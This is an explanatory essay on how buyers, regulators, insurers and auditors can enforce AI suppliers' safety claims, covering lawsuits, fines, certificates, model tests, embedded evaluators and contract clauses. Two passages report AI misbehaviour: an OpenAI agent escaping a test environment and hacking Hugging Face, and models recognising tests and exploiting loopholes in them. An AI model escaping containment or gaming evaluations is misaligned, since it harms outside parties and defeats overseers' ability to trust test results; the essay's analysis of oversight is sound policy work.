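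*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments choose stricter rules. It also concludes that the state needs stronger outside evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic.

### Consumer protection, securities and European law

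In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the hack and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls the omission a mistake.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). In November he sued. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and its conduct a public nuisance. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem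 every major AI lab has identified.

The suit could matter more to a supplier than SB 53, because giving up profits could cost far more than $1 million. Investigators can also uncover more than a customer can, because they can subpoena a company's internal documents. Taxpayers pay the investigators, who are likely to concentrate on cases that have already caused public alarm.

Florida has gone further by suing an executive as well as his company. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) describes the state's claim that OpenAI knowingly released and aggressively marketed a risky product. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed the complaint partly under the state's law against deceptive trade practices, and it seeks to hold Altman personally liable. An executive who might have to pay has a stronger reason to check the company's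 marketing claims.

A company that sells shares to the public can also be sued by its investors. In the US, they can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the fall in the share price below the offering price, unless the company shows that something else caused the fall. For Anthropic's $81.3 billion sale, a 1% fall would be worth about $813 million. Investors' lawyers usually take a percentage of what they recover, so they look for falsehoods that moved the share price, which a broken promise to one hospital probably wouldn't do.

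But legal liability doesn't make a statement easy to interpret. In a November 10 amendment to its S-1, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The day before, it had reported that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because Anthropic based the filing on what it expects from future models.

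The European Union has the largest fines. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, including models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). That threshold is a tenth of the American one. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice, which asks them to send the European Commission their safety framework and a report on each such model. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, with some exceptions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

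Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules or give it misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so its maximum fine would be roughly $1 billion. The public sees much less than the Commission does, and a false claim in a sales presentation wouldn't by itself break these rules.

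### Does a false claim still pay?

Suppose a false claim wins a $15 million contract, the size of the deal a financial-services customer paused during the Pentagon dispute. If half of the price is profit, G is $7.5 million. The table shows how likely exposure would have to be to make the claim unprofitable.

| What the supplier loses if someone exposes it | F | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
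| SB 53's maximum fine for one violation | $1 million | Even certain exposure isn't enough |
| New York's maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | Even certain exposure isn't enough |
| SB 53's maximum before the late amendments | $10 million | 75% |
| SB 53's maximum fine and ten other $15 million contracts | $76 million | 10% |
| The EU's maximum fine for Anthropic | About $1 billion | 0.75% |

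A company that repeats a claim in several documents might commit several violations, which would raise the fines. But the third column also assumes that exposure always leads to the maximum penalty, which overstates the effect of the laws. An attorney general has to discover the falsehood, decide to sue and then defeat a good-faith defence, while customers can leave as soon as they read the news. If someone exposes 10% of false claims and one exposure in five leads to a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $20,000.

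The risk of losing business is therefore the main deterrent in the United States. It works well when a company with many honestly won customers considers lying to one more, but badly when the company tells everyone the same lie. If a false claim wins ten contracts, G rises to $75 million, and losing ten others plus a $1 million fine deters the company only if the chance of exposure is at least about 99%. The deterrent is even weaker for a new company with few customers to lose.

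### A certificate for the process or evidence about the model?

Because the fines are small, buyers depend heavily on checks that make exposure more likely. The main ones examine quite different things.

| Check | What the checker examines | Who pays | What the checker can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, from an accredited auditor | Whether the company has procedures for managing AI and follows them | The company | A model that behaves badly despite the procedures |
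| Safety rating, from a nonprofit | Mostly published frameworks and test results | Mostly donors | Anything the company doesn't publish |
| Model test, from an outside laboratory or a government institute | How a particular version responds | The developer, donors or taxpayers | Rare failures, and failures that appear only in real use |
| Assessment by evaluators inside the company | Internal data, systems and decisions | Depends on the arrangement | Anything outside their access, and public proof of what they found |
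| Insurance, from an underwriter | How likely the supplier is to cause a claim | The supplier, through its premium | Harm that the policy excludes or that nobody notices |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI, much as ISO 9000 is for managing quality. Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025. To get one, a company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct problems. Suppose a company's procedures require a test for leaks of patient data before each release. An auditor can confirm that staff ran the test and recorded the result. But if the model did badly and a manager wrote down a reason for releasing it anyway, the company might still keep its certificate.

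Someone has to test a model to learn how it behaves, and this takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If a hospital tries a model on n typical cases and sees no serious error, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. It therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and 300,000 to show that it is below one in 100,000.

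Even this assumes that the test resembles real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them more often. The result also applies to only one version of the model. An ISO certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks, but Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. A buyer should ask for new test results with each version and treat the certificate as evidence about the company's practices.

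### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can check more if the developer lets them see its internal data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster.

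A bank reading the assessment has to trust METR's judgment because the bank can't examine most of the evidence behind it. This is still better than relying on Anthropic's word. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly how much they can't see. Similarly, when a developer removes material from the documents SB 53 requires, it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

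Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside its offices. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams, verify safety practices and report incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists evaluators with "employee-like access" as the third of those principles.

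Large American banks already have government examiners based in their offices, and the banks can't dismiss them. A developer that invites evaluators voluntarily, however, may be able to end the arrangement or limit what they publish. Before relying on evaluators, a buyer should therefore ask who can dismiss them and whether they may tell customers if they lose access.

### Insurance

An insurer has to price the risk that a supplier is careless. Suppose, as before, that a careless supplier has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. If a failure leads to a $100 million claim, the expected cost of insuring the careless supplier is $1 million a year, compared with $100,000 for the careful one. An insurer that could tell them apart would charge the careless supplier much more, and a buyer could learn something about their safety from the difference in premiums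 without inspecting either company.

The price is informative because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. An insurer that mistook the careless supplier for a careful one and charged it $100,000 would lose an average of $900,000 a year. For now, though, insurers have few past AI failures to learn from, so they may charge both suppliers a similar price. A policy also pays claims only up to its limit, so a buyer can learn little from the premium about catastrophes that would cost far more.

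### Putting a promise into the contract

A buyer doesn't have to wait for regulators or insurers. It can write a safety commitment into its own contract, even one that the supplier could otherwise withdraw at any time, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A useful clause would contain four things:

- a dated copy of the commitment, so that later edits to a web page don't change it;
- notice before any change, such as 60 days;
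- a right to inspect the records that show whether the supplier is keeping the commitment;
- a right to leave without penalty if the supplier withdraws or weakens it, with help towards the cost of moving.

Suppose a bank signs a three-year, $15 million contract with a clause that lets it leave and collect $2 million in moving costs if the supplier withdraws its safety commitment. After a year, $10 million remains, of which $5 million is profit for the supplier. If the supplier then withdraws the commitment, there is a 30% chance that the bank leaves, and the supplier would lose the $5 million in profit and pay the $2 million. The expected cost is 30% of $7 million, or $2.1 million, which comes to $210 million for 100 such customers. Without the clause, these customers would have to stay until their contracts ended.

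Buyers can also learn from a supplier's offer of the clause before anyone uses it. A supplier that sees a 5% chance of withdrawing the commitment has an expected cost of $10.5 million if it offers the clause to all 100 customers, and one that sees a 50% chance has an expected cost of $105 million. If the clause brings in $50 million of extra profit, only the first supplier gains by offering it, which meets Spence's condition for a separating outcome. A right to cancel for any reason, which two financial firms demanded from Anthropic, is a weaker signal because customers could also use it to leave a reliable supplier for a cheaper one.

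The exit right matters mainly to customers that have promised Anthropic a minimum spend, since many others can already leave with little notice. It is also weak if the buyer can't realistically move, so the supplier's help with moving costs matters. A customer that buys Claude through Amazon would need either Amazon's agreement to the clause or a separate contract with Anthropic. The two sides may also disagree about whether a new version of the policy is weaker, so the contract should name someone independent to decide. Having an independent decision also lets the supplier improve a rule that no longer works.

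Audit rights are most useful for checking promises that leave records, such as a promise to delete data. Buyers won't learn much from an audit about how a model behaves in rare situations. The buyer usually pays for the audit, so it can choose an auditor that doesn't depend on the supplier for work. A small clinic could share the cost with other buyers.

### Who checks the checkers?

All of these checks can fail if the checker has no reason to check carefully. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model this problem in regulatory markets, where a government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet the targets. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and the companies see that decision before they choose whether to work safely.

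Suppose careful checking costs $1 million more than careless checking, and a careless checker never catches anyone. Paying every checker the same fee gives them no reason to be careful, because a careless checker keeps more of it. A government bounty of $1.2 million for each unsafe company caught would also fail, because companies behave safely when they face a careful checker. That checker catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the extra $1 million. Checkers therefore become careless, and companies go back to behaving unsafely.

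Bova and colleagues recommend paying checkers by default and taking the payment back if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. The next table shows what each checker earns when companies work safely only if their checker is careful.

| Payment rule | Careful checker | Careless checker |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million for each catch | –$1 million | $0 |
| $1.2 million unless it misses something | $0.2 million | $0 |

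In general, careful checking pays under the second rule if

g > d / (1 – q²),

where g is the payment, d is the extra cost of careful checking, and q is the chance that a careless checker catches an unsafe company. The square appears because companies compete in pairs, and a checker keeps its payment only if it catches both. With q at zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost. With q at 50%, it has to be at least a third larger than that cost.

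The second rule doesn't work perfectly even in the model. Sometimes companies become safe no matter who is checking them. Checkers then save money by becoming careless, and unsafe work returns. When the risks are low, careful checking can also slow companies down for little benefit. The government still needs its own inspectors to find out what the checkers missed.

Auditors who issue certificates are usually paid something close to the flat fee, and a further problem is that the company being checked chooses them. Bova and colleagues compare complacent checkers with the credit-rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis. The website trust seals that attracted untrustworthy sites had a similar weakness. Investors' lawyers are paid something like a bounty, so they have little reason to study a supplier before something goes wrong.

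Insurance comes closest to the recommended rule, because the insurer keeps its premium unless a danger it underestimated leads to a claim. A group of banks could copy this when it hires an auditor. It could offer a good fee but hold back a third for two years, and keep that third if a serious breach emerges that a competent audit would have found. The auditor would then have a reason to look for problems the supplier would rather hide, but the banks would still depend on a journalist, an employee or an accident to reveal what the auditor had missed.
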